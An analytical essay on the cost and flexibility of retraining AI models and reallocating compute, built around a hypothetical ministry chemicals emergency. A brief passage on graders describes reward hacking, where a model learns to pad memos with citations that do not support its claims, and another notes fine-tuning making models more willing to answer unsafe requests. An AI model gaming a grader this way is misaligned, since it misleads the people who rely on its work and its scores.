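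Reinforcement learning doesn't have to change every weight. A grader that marks an attempt right or wrong supplies about one bit of information, however long the attempt was. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems, which gave it at most 320,000 bits to learn from. The smallest possible add-on, of rank 1, had 3 million parameters to store them in, and it matched full retraining. Hugging Face tried to replicate the result on a small model of its own, and according to The Weekly Kaitchup's *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems*, the finding seems to hold partially.

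Customers of a closed model can retrain it only if the developer sells retraining as a service. OpenAI bills reinforcement fine-tuning by time, so harder problems, which the model spends longer reasoning about, cost more. OpenAI also records the tokens used by any models that act as graders.

### Examples, tasks and graders

The $250 supervised run needs 10,000 worked examples. Each takes two hours to write at $50 to $100 an hour, so together they cost $1 million to $2 million, at least 4,000 times as much as the compute. The government has 50 experts, and writing the examples would occupy 125 for a month.

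*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) makes the same comparison for whole models. It estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, the text would have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as the training. Developers have mostly avoided this cost by using text that already existed, but an organisation retraining a model on work that nobody has written down has to pay for it.

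Practice tasks require software as well as expertise. An agent learning to use a customs system needs a copy it can safely break. SemiAnalysis describes building such copies, including replicas of existing websites, as slow, routine software engineering that AI companies mostly outsource. Barber and Denain mention a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice tasks in the following year.

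For the largest developers, compute is still the bigger expense. Anthropic spent nearly ten times that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Data and tasks cost more than compute when the training run is small, as it would be for a ministry.

The grader is the hardest part to get right. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. One of the interviewees' top concerns was reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the job. If a grader gives higher scores to memos with many citations, the model may learn to add citations that don't support its claims. Preventing this takes many rounds of revision, and quality tends to slip as more people build tasks.

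SemiAnalysis notes that RL has worked best where answers are easy to verify. Coding and mathematics are the standard examples. In the chemicals case, someone can easily check whether the model read the quantity on a delivery note correctly, so training should fix those misreadings. There is no answer key for judging whether a hospital's estimate of its stocks is believable. A panel of experts could score the model's judgements, but this would take time from experts the government is short of. Retraining is therefore least dependable for open-ended judgement, where the model is already weakest and retraining would help most.

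### A new model

If a model lacks too many of the needed capabilities, its holder can train another from scratch. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, divides training into pre-training and a second stage of RL, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave like an assistant. Citing the same post, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that total includes the RL, and many of the models used considerably fewer operations. A reply to that note points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

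At 40% use, the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 accelerators performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days. At $3 an hour per accelerator, the run would cost about $208 million, and during that time the cluster couldn't run the instances it otherwise would. The 29 days don't include data preparation, the experiments that come before a large run, or the testing after it.

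A developer may be able to get much of the benefit of a new model by training an old one further. Kaplan measures pre-training by loss, which is how well a model predicts text before any RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet Radar Digital gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index as 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The index combines results from different test set-ups, so small gaps don't mean much, but the larger ones suggest that further training can produce these gains.

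| Level | Compute for the example model | What people must supply | Shortest time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on, from worked examples | 56 accelerator-hours | 10,000 examples, or 20,000 expert hours | About an hour on 50 accelerators |
| All weights, from worked examples | 83 accelerator-hours | The same | About half an hour on 150 accelerators |
| All weights, by RL | 44,000 accelerator-hours | 1,000 practice tasks and a reliable grader | 3.6 days |
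| New model | 69 million accelerator-hours | Tens of trillions of tokens, then tasks and graders | 29 days on 100,000 accelerators |

Only the last row takes nearly as long as people expect AI training to take. In the other rows, the computation finishes in hours or days, and the overall schedule depends on people.

### Forgetting

The same weights in a network help with chemistry, Portuguese, arithmetic and refusing requests when appropriate, so changing them to improve one skill can damage another. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting.

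Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much supervised fine-tuning and RL make models forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested them on unrelated skills. The RL versions learned the new tasks and kept nearly all their old ability. The supervised versions learned the tasks just as well but forgot much more, and in mathematics even small gains came with a large loss of other skills.

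Their explanation is that RL changes the model's behaviour less. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model's probabilities p and the new model's probabilities q,

KL = Σ p log(p/q),

averaged over prompts from the new task. Imagine a question with two equally good answers, each of which the old model gives half the time. RL rewards both, so the probabilities can stay where they are and the divergence is zero. A set of worked examples that happens to use the first answer 90% of the time drags the model towards 90/10, for a divergence of 0.51, although its answers are no better than before.

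The distance between the retrained model and the old one accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with pictures of digits and clothes, and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training with correct labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to the old one, it forgot even less than it did with RL. So staying close to the old model seems to matter more than the training method. They did not test whether the pattern holds in frontier models.

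Preserving more of what a model has already learned can slow its retraining. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 paper on the same 3-billion-parameter language model, found that supervised training adapted the model faster than RL but damaged more of its existing circuits.

Newer work suggests that supervised training can cause less forgetting than earlier results implied. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting came from aggressive training settings. When they repeated an earlier tool-use experiment with smaller steps and smaller batches of examples, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its old skills. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) found that supervised training on expert examples, rewritten into a form the model might have produced itself,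 could often cause less forgetting than strong methods in which a model learns from its own attempts.

Good training settings don't always remove the trade-off between learning new skills and keeping old ones. In Joshi and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, chemistry training raised the score on new chemistry questions by 34.6 points and lowered scores elsewhere by only 1.4. Training for the American bar exam raised the exam score by 23.3 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 9.9. When they allowed at most 2 points of forgetting, the bar exam gain shrank to 7.3. Another method, in which the model learns from its own attempts, guided by worked examples, did better on the bar exam, with a gain of 26.7 points and a loss of 5.4 elsewhere.

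Add-ons don't prevent forgetting either. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) retrained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters for legal and medical work. Models with higher-rank add-ons learned more law but also forgot more of everything else.

Anyone who keeps the original model file can undo the effects of retraining by loading it again. Forgetting matters mainly when one instance needs both the old skill and the new one. For example, if an AI analyst has learned about solvents but can no longer understand a Portuguese safety sheet, that is a problem even when another copy that reads Portuguese is available.

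### Testing the model again

Developers can miss the damage from retraining if they run only a few tests. When Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on law, its score on a standard test of general knowledge rose by 0.4% and its score for following instructions rose by 0.7%, but its ability to work across languages fell by 16.4%.

Narrow training also changed how models behaved by default. After supervised training on law, Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt requests that left out some details. Llama models became less likely to refuse unsafe requests after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A ministry would notice the first change quickly, because officials often ask vague questions, but it might not notice the second until somebody exploited it. Joshi and his co-authors cite a paper whose title warns that fine-tuning compromises safety "even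 when users do not intend to".

Nothing in the training run shows whether the model is severely forgetting its old skills. Joshi and his co-authors tracked how far the weights had moved and how well the model was learning the new task, and neither measure distinguished the runs that caused severe forgetting from those that didn't. The holder has to test the old skills directly, and may have to do so for every setting it tries.

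That work can be reduced. Joshi and his co-authors' full search covered 21 combinations of settings and tested nine kinds of old skill for each. A shortcut that moved to gentler settings whenever forgetting passed 2 points tried only four combinations, and it found the best choice for two of the three tasks. Testing just general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choices as testing all nine skills. But these shortcuts work only for skills that somebody has thought to test.

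Tests of long tasks are expensive because a model needs many tokens to finish them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At GPT-5's old output price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt could cost $300. Trying 21 settings three times each would cost about $19,000 for this one test, while the four settings of the shortcut would cost $3,600. A developer could easily afford this and a ministry could manage it, but the need for experts to mark open-ended work is a more serious constraint.

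### Specialists and general models

Retraining a model for one job can produce a specialist that outperforms the general model it came from. One recent model, retrained for chemistry, beats its general parent by 34.6 points on chemistry questions, costs the same to run, and has lost little of its ability on other tasks. This doesn't show that it would beat a frontier model many times its size.

A specialist can also be much smaller than the general model it replaces. Developers often build one by distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". SemiAnalysis considers distillation better than RL for small models. A student with 7 billion active parameters needs about 1/29 as many operations per token as a model with 200 billion. For a large job, such as reading a million delivery notes, the student is the better choice if it reads them well enough.

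| Type of model | Accuracy on the chosen job | Running cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | Good on common work, uneven elsewhere | High | Wide |
| The same model with an add-on | Usually higher, if the examples and grading are good | Slightly more | Wide, with some forgetting |
| Small distilled specialist | Can approach its teacher's on a narrow job | Low | Narrow |

A specialised model's accuracy advantage over general models may not last. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung released the tiny recursive model, an extreme specialist with only 7 million parameters, trained to solve visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI tests. The Weekly Kaitchup presents it as a tool for very specific problems. It solved about 8% of the harder set, while Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro managed about 5%. About six weeks later, in November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, although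 the tiny model remained far cheaper to run.

A cost advantage lasts longer. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, general models will take roughly 16 months to eliminate a 29-fold advantage in running cost, assuming the specialist doesn't improve. An organisation with steady work can easily recover the cost of building a specialist in that time, but one that faces a new emergency every few months probably can't.

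### A stock of specialists

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a central AI executive that keeps producing distilled copies of itself for particular jobs and then reabsorbs what they have learned. A copy that runs a data centre, for example, would have a deep technical understanding of every component in it. He expects copies to specialise in skills because skills seem to take up many parameters. Facts take little space to store, so a plumbing model would have little reason to lose its knowledge of physics. He notes that a Llama model with 7 billion parameters already stores more information about both leaking drains and particle physics than any non-expert has.

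On its face, a firm with specialised models has less fungible cognition than a firm with one general model. A government with specialists in chemicals, infections and banking, for example, has no expert to assign when a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable. Its banking specialists also can't take on chemicals work when they have little to do.

However, training a specialist leaves the general parent model intact. The government can brief the parent on cables the same day and train a cable specialist later if the work continues. A human organisation can't keep a copy of a doctor from before she trained as a surgeon.

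If the specialists are add-ons, they can share a loaded copy of the parent. Software can batch conversations that use different add-ons, reading the parent's weights once for all of them. The rack in Epoch AI's calculation serves 869 conversations and needs 1.3 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each. If those conversations were split among ten separate models of the same size, the rack would have to read ten sets of weights, and the same output would take 9.1 seconds. With ten add-ons, each 0.4% of the parent's size, it would take about 1.34 seconds. Moving capacity from banking to chemicals then requires little more than changing which add-on each new conversation uses.

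Because BA is a correction to one particular W, an add-on trained for this year's model won't generally work on next year's. Each time the parent changes, the holder has to train and test the add-ons again. The examples, practice tasks and graders carry over, although some will be too easy for the new model. These are usually the expensive part, so a ministry should make sure that it owns them as well as the add-on.

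Small distilled specialists are less flexible, because a holder may buy only enough chips to run them. Hardware that runs 29 small students has enough computing power for only one instance of the 200-billion-parameter parent, and may not have enough memory to load it at all. When the cable breaks, the holder still has the parent model but cannot run most of its instances. The problem is worse if the chips were designed for particular models. A firm that specialises to save money on hardware therefore loses some ability to handle surprises, as a factory does when it sells its spare machines.

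Patel's other step, reabsorbing what the specialists learn, is not yet reliable. Thede and his co-authors tried blending the weights of retrained models with those of the originals. The more of the retrained weights they kept, the better the blended model did on law, but the more it forgot. Joshi and his co-authors had more success training one small model on chemistry, then tool use, then law, without catastrophic forgetting at any stage. Three skills in a 7-billion-parameter model are much less than the experience of a whole firm, but the result suggests that a parent model can at least learn several skills in turn.

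### Fifty chemists and one month

The government could try to produce a chemicals specialist while its briefed model carries on with the first survey. If each practice task takes two hours to build, its 50 experts could write 1,000 in a 40-hour week, assuming programmers had the graders and a copy of the customs database ready. The RL run would take about four days. Trying four settings side by side would occupy roughly 2,000 accelerators and cost about $530,000. The experts could then spend ten hours each reading a total of 500 memos from the retrained model, while automated tests covered languages, refusals and other old skills. The specialist would start work around the middle of the month if nothing went wrong, but the start could easily slip past the end of the month if the grader rewarded the wrong thing.

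This would take 2,500 hours of the experts' time, enough to check 2,500 memos at an hour each. If 40% of those were unacceptable, the experts would catch 1,000 bad memos. With half of the 100,000 memos still to come, retraining would match that by turning just 2% of them from unacceptable to acceptable. That should be easy for gaps a grader can check, such as misread delivery notes and confused solvent grades. Retraining may not achieve it if most of the bad memos fail because the model relied on a hospital's miscount of its own stocks.

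## Moving computing power between uses

Retraining the chemicals model at four settings would occupy about 2,000 accelerators for four days. After that, the government would want the same chips to run the finished specialist, and the next month it might want them for work on tax fraud. According to Premise 5, a holder can shift compute between uses like this. Any GPU can do the arithmetic for any ordinary model, so the premise is true in principle, but a switch can take from a few seconds to several months.

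### Swapping one model for another

*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for sharing chips at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The paper divides what a running model needs into four layers: the prepared software, the weights, the caches of its conversations, and its unfinished requests. An operator who simply shuts the model down loses all four. Restarting a large model then takes more than four minutes, mostly to restore the software and weights.

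ModelLess instead moves the weights and software state into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processor. A large model spread over eight chips can free those chips in about one second and resume in about four.

Saving those minutes matters because many idle periods are short. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of traffic from 1,100 chips serving rarely used models. If the operator lends out a chip whenever its model has had no requests for a minute, the owner needs it back about 99 times a day, and half of the loans last about a minute or less. With a five-second recovery, the operator could lend out 38% of all chip time and still serve the owners acceptably, compared with less than 8% with a four-minute restart. Both figures are upper limits, reachable only if other work is always waiting and the free chips are in convenient places.

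The borrower also loses less if the operator pauses its unfinished requests instead of restarting them. In a four-hour test on one server, pausing gave the borrower 22% more tokens for the same chip time.

### From training to inference and back

A model in training takes up far more memory than a finished one, but the chips can all save their contents at the same time. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and a link of 64 gigabytes per second to its host computer, saving the full contents takes at least 1.25 seconds, whether there are eight chips or 8,000. The host needs enough spare memory to hold everything.

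Google uses this approach for reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating attempts and updating the weights. Chips assigned to one phase often sit idle during the other, and *Minimize idle accelerators* (Lamba and Kamal, 2026) puts the idle time at 40% to 60%. When a job signals that it has finished a phase, Google's time-slicing software freezes the job, copies its state to host memory and restores a second job in its place. In early tests, this raised the share of time that the chips were busy from about 40% to 70%.

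The test that Lamba, Berce and colleagues report in *RL Post-Training* was small, with one server of eight H100 chips, a model with 7 billion parameters and two jobs. Two jobs that each keep a server busy 40% of the time would together keep one busy 80% of the time if neither slowed down. A result of 70% therefore suggests that each ran at roughly seven-eighths of its normal speed, on half the hardware. That is a good trade for most holders, although larger models need more host memory and take longer to copy. Each job also has to release the chips itself, and one has to wait if both need them at once.

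Many companies keep their training chips and their serving chips in different data centres. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, found that sending a model's weights from one cluster to the other could take up to 145 seconds. This delay is a problem for reinforcement learning, which produces new weights at every step, though it hardly matters for a model that moves once. They cut the transfer to less than 20 seconds, even over a slow link, by sending only the weights that had changed, fewer than 5% of the total. Their system could then generate practice attempts on serving chips with spare capacity. In a replay of one day's traffic, serving chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average.

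Companies can move some computing power between uses on a daily schedule, without fast switching. DeepSeek said in a 2025 description of its service, reposted by Atlas Cloud, that it used all its servers for customers at busy times of day and moved some to research and training at night.

Network layout makes it easier to move chips from training to inference than the other way. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly, so they need very fast links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). One copy of a finished model needs fast links only among the few dozen chips that hold it. An operator can divide a training cluster into many small groups for inference, but 2,000 chips scattered across 40 sites won't make a good training cluster. Google's *TPU Dynamic Slicing on GKE with Kueue and LeaderWorkerSet*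 describes how to regroup TPUs into smaller or larger linked sets, but this works only where the cables already exist.

### Why a chip isn't just a chip

At the launch of the AA-AgentPerf test in June 2026, NVIDIA reported 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference. The count depends on how fast each agent has to run. One NVIDIA post gives the standard as at least 30 tokens per second for three-quarters of requests, with the first token arriving within 10 seconds for 95% of them. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) lists 20 tokens per second for the slowest tier, as does another NVIDIA post. It is therefore unclear which speed applied to the 57.5 figure, though it was probably 20 or 30 tokens per second.

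A more serious problem with the comparison is that NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 system and warned that this setup might have more room for improvement. The test no longer reports a single number of agents for each tier. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now describes a curve of total output against speed, which is harder to quote but more informative.

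Even so, much of the gap is probably real. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight H200s has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so loading the weights leaves 41 gigabytes per chip for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s, with 288 gigabytes each, can share one copy of the weights, which leaves 277 gigabytes per chip. That is nearly seven times as much room per chip for agents, and the GB300s also have faster arithmetic and better links. Memory makes a large difference even between closely related chips. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much output from the GB300 as from the GB200, which has two-thirds as much memory.

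A GB300 is rated for only about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H200. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an August 2025 survey in which the GB300 also cost about 2.5 times as much to rent, at $3.96 an hour against $1.60 for the H200. At those prices, an agent costs about 7 cents an hour on the GB300 and $1.14 on the H200. A holder whose work is limited by raw arithmetic might be indifferent between the two chips, but one who wants to run agents should prefer the GB300.

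Moving to another manufacturer's chips also requires new software. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's software ran DeepSeek V4 badly at first, and that engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by day 26. A government forced to switch to AMD chips on the first day would have had less than 1% of the performance available on day 26.

### Chips built only for inference

Some chips can run models but are poorly suited to training them. Training needs more memory per weight, more precise arithmetic for some steps, and fast links among thousands of chips. A designer who leaves these out can use the saved space and power to produce tokens faster or more cheaply. The million AI researchers in AI 2027 would run mostly on chips like this.

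The holder of these "inference-only" chips can't easily use them to pre-train a new model, but can use them to generate the attempts for reinforcement learning. Generating attempts took more than 70% of the total time in Gao and colleagues' measurements, so the chips can handle the most time-consuming part of one important kind of training.

More specialized chips sacrifice more flexibility. Some store a model's weights in SRAM, which is very fast memory on the processor itself but takes up a lot of space. If each chip has 500 megabytes of it, a one-terabyte model needs 2,000 chips. Those chips could serve users extremely quickly, but switching to a model twice as large would require another 2,000. A chip with one kind of neural network built into its circuits would be even cheaper to run, but it would be nearly worthless if developers moved to a different kind.

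### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025. R&D had a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled in 2025, so it could have changed the shares just by giving more of the new chips to inference, without moving any existing chips from R&D.

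Only a small share of the R&D half goes to the final training runs for released models. In 2024, those runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, according to Epoch AI, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest pays for experiments and other research, which a company can probably postpone more easily than a half-finished training run or a service with paying customers.

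Developers don't control all the chips that run their models. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, using compute that may equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own. OpenAI can't reassign those chips to research. Google DeepMind is similarly limited because its parent company rents out many of its chips and uses others for things like advertising.

### Renting, contracts and borders

A developer short of chips can rent them, even from a competitor. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's own AI lab, formerly called xAI, had been using them. This is some of the best evidence for premise 5, because a large amount of hardware moved from one company's models to another's without anyone building a new data centre.

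It was expensive, at $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour, roughly three times the 2025 survey price for similar chips on three-year contracts. The deal may include other services, but a shortage probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May.

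Long contracts make capacity harder to shed, and SemiAnalysis considers five years typical. A company that overestimated its needs can try to rent the excess to someone else. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported in late 2026 that some were doing so, according to brokers. As with the owner of the oil field, part of this flexibility comes from being able to sell, and that part would disappear if everyone had surplus servers at once.

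The software in *SageServe* (2025) predicts demand and moves models between regions to match. It reduced GPU-hours by 25% in a replay of a week's traffic with more than 10 million requests. A ministry that had promised companies to keep their stock records inside the country couldn't use all of this flexibility to move models between regions.

Export rules limit who can get which chips and affect how manufacturers design them. US rules have long restricted sales of NVIDIA's best chips to China, so NVIDIA made weaker versions, including the H20 that Ant Group used. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, so it is quite good at producing tokens but poor at large-scale training. A Chinese company with plenty of H20s can move them among finished models much more easily than it can use them to train a new one.

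### Compute used here can't be used there

Even when chips are easy to move to a new use, whoever was using them has to give up that work. The opportunity cost of the new use is the value of the best alternative.

Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* shows how hard this can be to manage. About 150 researchers at Ai2, a research institute, share thousands of NVIDIA chips and typically ask for two to three times as many as there are. Under the old system, some researchers ran empty jobs to keep chips available for later. Eventually, every job on the cluster was marked high priority, which made the label useless. Ai2 now gives research projects budgets of GPU time, and a scheduler chooses among jobs based on those budgets. Ministries would face the same temptation in the chemicals emergency, since each can call its own work urgent.

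Greater fungibility raises the opportunity cost of each use of a chip. If a chip can run only one old model, keeping it on that model sacrifices little. But the current use of a GB300 that could also train a vaccine model or search for tax fraud is justified only if it is worth more than either alternative.

When compute is scarce, people can still be useful at tasks AI does better. An essay on Econlib illustrates this principle, called comparative advantage, with a master weaver who is faster than an apprentice at everything but leaves the bobbins to the apprentice, because winding yarn would take time away from the loom. In the chemicals case, suppose an AI agent can screen 100 company records or check four memos in an hour, while an official can screen five records or check one memo. In the time each takes to check a memo, the agent could screen 25 records and the official only five. The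 official should therefore check memos and leave the records to the agent, although the agent is faster at both.

One objection is that the supply of compute keeps growing. Once the agents have screened every record, they can check the memos too. Even before that, cheaper compute reduces what the official's work is worth. An agent that costs $40 an hour can check a memo for $10, so the ministry has little reason to pay a person more than that. If the agent's price falls to $4 an hour, the check costs $1. The essay acknowledges this problem through a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

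The essay replies that compute will stay scarce, partly because transistors can shrink only so far. I don't find the physical limit very reassuring, because by the essay's own figures, the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, while transistors shrank far less. Growing demand is a better reason to expect scarcity for now. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

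### What the analysts would displace

Ten thousand agents at 30 tokens per second each would produce 300,000 tokens per second, about the middle of the range that the chemicals job needs. NVIDIA's figures imply that running these agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro would take 174 GB300s or about 7,100 H200s. The H200 count is three and a half times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. With a frontier model that runs one to five agents per chip, the same agents would need 2,000 to 10,000 GB300s.

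The table compares this with the compute of the five developers that Epoch AI covers. It uses H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI (2026) calculates from how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Share needed for DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | Share needed for a frontier model on GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 0.4% | 0.3–1.5% |
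| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 0.5% | 0.3–1.6% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.6% | 0.4–2.1% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.7% | 0.5–2.5% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 1.2% | 0.8–4.1% |

If OpenAI took the largest amount entirely from R&D, it would lose about 3% of its R&D compute for the month. That is like stopping all its research for just under a day. The company could probably do this by delaying some experiments, and customers wouldn't notice.

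A ministry with its own small cluster, say 1,000 H200s normally used to look for tax fraud, would have to give up much more. The cluster could run about 1,400 agents, probably too few even on the lowest estimate of what the chemicals job needs, and the fraud work would stop completely. Renting 174 GB300s for the month would cost about $1.4 million at the price Google pays SpaceX. If DeepSeek's model is good enough and somebody has the chips to rent out, the ministry should leave its own cluster on tax fraud.

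## Whether more instances do more useful work

Running 10,000 agents for a month is worth the money only if the last few thousand discover things the others would have missed. Premise 6 is that they do, and the evidence for it is excellent for some kinds of work and poor for others.

### Four thousand separate problems

The best example comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 open problems, all from what it calls an internal frontier model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). It classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds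 more results on major math problems*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

Suppose every attempt takes three hours. One instance working through the list would need 12,000 hours, or about 16 months. Four thousand instances would need three hours and use the same total computing.

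Running many attempts in parallel works because none depends on another's result, and each solved problem is useful even if the others stay unsolved. A failed attempt wastes only its own computing, as long as someone notices the failure. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

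Putting more instances on the same problem is a different matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. But a 9% success rate across 4,000 problems could mean that the model solves 9% of them on almost every attempt and never solves the rest, in which case a second attempt adds almost nothing. And without a way to check the answers, whoever runs the model ten times can't tell which of the ten proofs to believe.

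Even these manuscripts weren't entirely independent of one another. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 a day after posting them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

### Steps that have to wait

Few jobs divide as neatly as a list of open problems. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the cost of the parts that don't divide. If a share p of a job can be split among n instances and the rest has to happen in order, then

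speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If a job takes one instance 100 days, and 95 days of that work can be divided among instances, ten instances finish it in 14.5 days. A thousand instances get through the divisible part in 2.3 hours but still need five days for the rest, so they finish about 19.6 times faster than one instance. No number of instances can make the job 20 times faster. If 99% of the work could be divided, the same thousand instances would finish 91 times faster than one, so finding a better way to split the work can speed up a job more than adding instances.

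Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size, but a holder with a thousand instances can also give them a bigger job. If the instances spend 95 days on divisible work instead of 2.3 hours, they do a thousand times as much of it as one instance would in the same time, and the five days of sequential work hardly reduce the gain. A government that wants to survey more companies therefore gains more from extra instances than one that wants the same survey sooner.

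Faster instances help with the sequential part of a task. In AI 2027's example, an operator could make each instance 30 times faster by running far fewer of them, which would cut five days of sequential reasoning to four hours. The extra speed wouldn't shorten five days spent waiting for a company to count the drums in its warehouse.

### The same mistake a thousand times

Sometimes a holder wants many instances to judge the same question, in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. How well this works depends on how often they make the same mistake. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two instances (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then n judgements are worth

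n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this from the variance of an average. Each of the n judgements contributes its own variance, and each pair adds some more because its errors overlap. The number of pairs grows with the square of n, so the overlap soon dominates.

If the correlation r between instances' judgements is 0.3, ten instances count as 2.7 independent judgements and 1,000 count as about 3.3. The number of independent judgements can never exceed 1/r, however many instances are added.

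Measured correlations are often at least this high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best model alone. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if the judges were independent. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since people disagreed about many of the items. But human annotators counted as 5.8 independent votes, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the models' shared errors.

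Those models came from different developers, while the government's analysts would be instances of one model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested seven small and medium-sized open-weight models by having each judge 150 answers ten times. The correlations between a model's repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

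Using models from several suppliers helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers. More worryingly, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The most accurate model available to check another's work may therefore also be one of the least independent.

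The evidence on open-ended work is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 questions that each had many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

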